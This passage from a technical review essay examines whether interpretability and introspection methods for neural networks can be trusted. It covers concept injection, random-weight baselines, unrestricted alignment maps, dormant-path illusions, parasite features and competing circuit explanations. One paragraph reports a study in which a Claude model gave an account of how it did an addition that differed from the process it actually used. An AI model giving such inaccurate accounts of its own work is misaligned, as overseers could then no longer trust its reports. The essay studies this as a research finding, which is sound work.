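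But the report doesn't have to involve any awareness of a change. In one test, the researchers injected nothing and started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. The most likely next word was still "elephant", which was already present in the J-space while the model processed the question. A model asked for a word may simply output the most active one.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The model must use information not available from its input, and it must represent its own representation, not just have one. The paper re-examines an experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models could have predicted the labels from the input alone. In tests like Lindsey's, models could not reliably tell a change to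 their activations from a change to the text they were reading. They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting where it came from.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues say a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is also more reliable than any method available to someone else that takes as little computation. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models seemed to introspect by a looser definition but not by this one. For example, a model that infers a high temperature from its own erratic text uses evidence that any reader has.

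A model's account of its own reasoning can also be wrong while its answer is right. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2025 study in which a Claude model added two numbers by estimating the rough size of the sum and working out the last digit separately. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its answer and its explanation came from different processes, as when a person explains a choice with a reason that played no part in it.

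Claude's descriptions of experience also depend on the J-space, whether they are about Claude itself or a person. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens vectors in the first third of the workspace layers, Claude's descriptions of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of how a person feels while waiting by the phone for bad news. The ablation seems to have reduced a general tendency to write about experience.

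In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026), one of Butlin's co-authors, repeated several of the past year's concept injection experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy". Other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection, and some models tend to deny having mental states, which makes their answers harder to interpret. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies that do not let outsiders inject concepts into them. Shiller concludes that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models differ from open ones, in which simpler explanations can explain much of the apparent introspection.

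## Can these tests find a function that is not there?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time indicated that parts of its brain responded to the emotions in the pictures. This false result arose because a scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, a test with a 5% error rate will pick out about 500 of them.

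*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. A network with random weights has not learned any function, yet probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of such networks. In the paper's own example, BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this to some extent.

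Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, as it would the salmon's. In harder cases, the effect is too large to be chance, but it also appears in an untrained network. Random weights scramble the information about a sentence's words without erasing it, so the activations for "terrible" still differ from those for "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Similarly, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for how interpretable an SAE feature is don't separate trained models from random ones.

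### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will score its errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where q is a question such as "what is the output if we swap this component?" and D measures the disagreement. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case: it is 1 − L when the questions are random swaps and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

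The researchers then report how uncertain the estimate is and compare it with stated alternatives. The simplest alternative is the same network with random weights. Suppose an explanation scores 85% on the trained network, and the same method scores lower on each of 20 random copies. If the trained network were no different from the copies, it would score highest of the 21 only about 4.8% of the time. Narrower comparisons include giving random weights to one block, to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, and using a copy from early in training, to test whether the result appears before the ability does.

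These comparisons require few resources, but they can't correct every error. The method may be measuring something other than what the researcher claims, or several incompatible explanations may fit the results equally well. The paper treats the second problem as deeper, and the mathematics of causal abstraction shows how severe it can be.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The swaps in causal abstraction require an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher applies the map to the base and source activations, copies the variable's numbers from the source to the base, and reverses the map to get ordinary activations again. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, so it can only pick out directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

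Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. Consider a network that adds three numbers, and the false hypothesis that one of its layers keeps the first number separate. The base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, so swapping the first number should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. An unrestricted map can arrange this as follows:

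1. It splits every activation into two parts and labels one of them "the first number".
2. The swap puts that part of the source next to the other part of the base. No real input produces this pair.
3. Nothing in the network's normal behaviour determines which activation the pair should become. The map can therefore turn it into any spare activation that makes the network answer 9, such as one very close to the activation for 2, 3, 4.
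4. It does the same for every other pair.

The swaps all succeed, but only because the map contains a table of the required answers.

The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Every input must produce a different activation in each layer, so that the activations identify the inputs the map is combining. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must already do the task correctly, because the map can't change the network's answers when there is no swap. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, though they know of exceptions to some.

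The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to find one by training. In the first task, a network judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the variables for equality became much harder to find in the network's third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested a particular location for the variables. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

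They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence about two people with the right name. The hypothesis was that the model represents the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, because these models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training.

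The IIA was low when the test sentences contained names the map had not been trained on. The map had learned to handle particular names, which explains how it could succeed on a model that had learned nothing.

### Can one justify a limit on the map?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't store a table of answers in this way. On the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But networks compute non-linear functions and need not store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies of concepts that networks encode non-linearly. Allowing only linear maps may miss these concepts, but allowing any map lets researchers find whatever they look for.

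Sutter and colleagues intuitively favour linear maps but admit they can't give an argument for them. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Researchers had the same dispute about how complex a probe should be, and control tasks did not settle it.

Philosophers met this problem earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the states of the computation. Critics argued that such mappings are so easy to find that the claim becomes trivial. David Chalmers answered that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match. The theorem shows that a causal requirement still isn't enough if there is no limit on how the mapping defines the parts. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging mappings by how well they generalise and predict.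 The failure on new names is a reason to reject a particular mapping under this standard, and it doesn't require assuming that all representations are linear.

### How a patch can wake a dormant path

Patches along a single direction can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. Let the input x be −1 for a circle and 1 for a square. The hidden units are

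h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x,

and the output is 2h2 + h3. The shape reaches the output through h3. The output ignores h1, which makes it disconnected. It would respond to h2, but h2 is dormant because it is 0 on every input.

The experimenter now leaves h3 alone and looks only at the two-dimensional space of h1 and h2. The network receives a circle, and they copy different parts of this space from a run on a square.

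| Copied from the square | (h1, h2) | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | Circle |
| h1 | (1, 0) | −1 | Circle |
| h2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | Circle |
| h1 and h2 | (1, 0) | −1 | Circle |
| Position along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 | Square |

The two runs differ by 1.41 along the diagonal, so the last swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). The diagonal distinguishes the shapes because it includes h1, and it can change the output because it includes h2. The swap therefore turns a difference that doesn't affect the output into activity on a path that the network never uses. An experimenter would conclude that the diagonal carries the shape, even though copying the whole space has no effect.

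This can happen in large models. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the block's activations can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the two names in one such block. Patching the direction it found reduced the margin between the right and the wrong name by 47%, but patching the whole block increased the margin by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 141%, enough to reverse the average preference, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same removal.

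They also connect the illusion to fact editing. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of small weight change that ROME makes, so an edit can work by activating a dormant path in a block that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check would also reject h3, the unit that really carries the signal. If the input is 1 and the source is 5, patching h3 changes the output to 5. When they remove the part of h3's direction that doesn't affect the output, patching changes the output to only 1.8.

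That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, brings the output back to 5. But the same is true of the diagonal, because this network has a single output and only one direction in its hidden layer affects it, so the example can't show whether the check is fair.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs naturally vary a network's activations in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that describes this variation well will usually have a disconnected part. They regard this as an ordinary fact about distributed representations. They count the GPT-2 result as finding nothing, because patching the suspicious direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases. A margin can halve while behaviour stays the same, for example when the probability of the right name falls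 from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that accounts for half the margin still matters.

The two groups agree on where the information is. Both found the order of the names in the residual stream with a single direction, which flipped 70% to 75% of answers, and neither thinks the block of neurons contributes much. Requiring a high IIA would have prevented this mistake, but it would not help with another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer for that pair, so it can score perfectly without showing how the model recalls facts in general.

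### Parasite features

A high IIA can be misleading even when the map is linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with an extra neuron that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron. The model also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A map can combine the two, so that patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" changes "is" to "are". The experiment then suggests that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, which is false of both English and the model.

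They call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, with no real connection between them. The model uses the steering direction all the time, unlike the dormant unit in Makelov's example. They also found parasite features in practice, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, by running DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

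In the imagined case, changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt would expose the error, because the model would still write "is". Such an error is harder to expose in arithmetic, where a false account of the intermediate steps can agree with every normal answer.

### Activations outside the normal range

Activating a dormant path puts the network in a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions commonly do this. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from one point and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same happens with almost any other shape. The paper tests three common methods (patching with an average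 difference, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and DAS), and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a move is harmless if it does not affect later layers, or if it changes only the size of a number and later layers use only its sign. But it can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues describe a small network that outputs "A" when any of three hidden units is active. Real examples of A activate the first or second unit, and no real input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B to one example of B makes the network output "A", but only by activating the third unit. The experiment seems to confirm that the difference represents the category, even though the network normally uses the other two units to identify A.

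To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment to keep each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, it cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, but the IIA hardly showed the difference, staying above 99% in both cases. Alignments that kept closer to natural activations also transferred better to unfamiliar categories. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance makes hidden paths less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

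### Several explanations that all fit

Even an experiment without these faults may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched this network for circuits and found many that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly on its own, as well as several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network with an IIA of 100%, each in more than one place.

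The toy network from the first section, in which h1 and h3 both hold the shape, has the same problem on a smaller scale. A circuit containing only h1 gives the right answer on every input, and so does one containing only h3. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help, and an accurate report would list both. A richer set of interventions can show that neither circuit fully explains the network, because reversing h1 alone produces a tie, which neither predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that running fewer tests on a network can only increase the number of explanations that fit the results.

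*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. Méloux and colleagues note that some researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control the network. Researchers do need one to claim that a function is in one particular place.

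### Which safeguard catches which error?

The errors in this section have different causes, so no single check catches them all.

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks, shuffled labels | Structure that comes from the inputs or from the method | A wrong route inside a trained network |
| Predictions for new inputs | A map that has memorised its examples | Directions that are wrongly linked but respond to new inputs too |
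| Limits on the map | A map that computes the answer itself | Parasite features, and information in non-linear form |
| Keeping activations in their natural range | Many dormant paths | A false link to a path the network does use |
| Agreement between methods | Errors peculiar to one method | Errors that the methods share |

An untrained network mainly shows what a method can find when the network has learned nothing. A weak trained model can serve a similar purpose, as GPT-2 did in Han and colleagues' study of reasoning. Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. The direction that DAS found in GPT-2's block of neurons might well outperform one found in an untrained network, since GPT-2 had learned the order of the names, but it would still be in the wrong place.

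The new inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. Sutter's non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences with unfamiliar names. Another useful control is to search for a function that the network is known not to have, such as making verbs agree with gender. If the search succeeds, the method's other successes are weaker evidence.

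Agreement between methods is most informative when they would fail in different ways. In GPT-2, the result of patching the whole block of neurons contradicted the result of patching one direction in it, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong. A linear probe and a linear alignment search could agree on a parasite feature, because the probe can read the subject's gender.

Hu and colleagues put these checks into a wider order. They start from the warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

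1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Separate the information a component holds from the information the network uses.
3. Separate evidence that a component matters from evidence about what it does.
4. Work out how the roles of different components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, then reconsider the unit.

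For the third, they recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. This would help against false routes, because a patch that activates a dormant path may give the right answer while the intermediate steps look wrong. For the fifth, they cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, even as the components that carried it out changed. In such cases a claim about the algorithm can hold even when a claim about a particular attention head does not. However, repetition alone does not protect against parasite features, since any competent model of English is likely to have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb.
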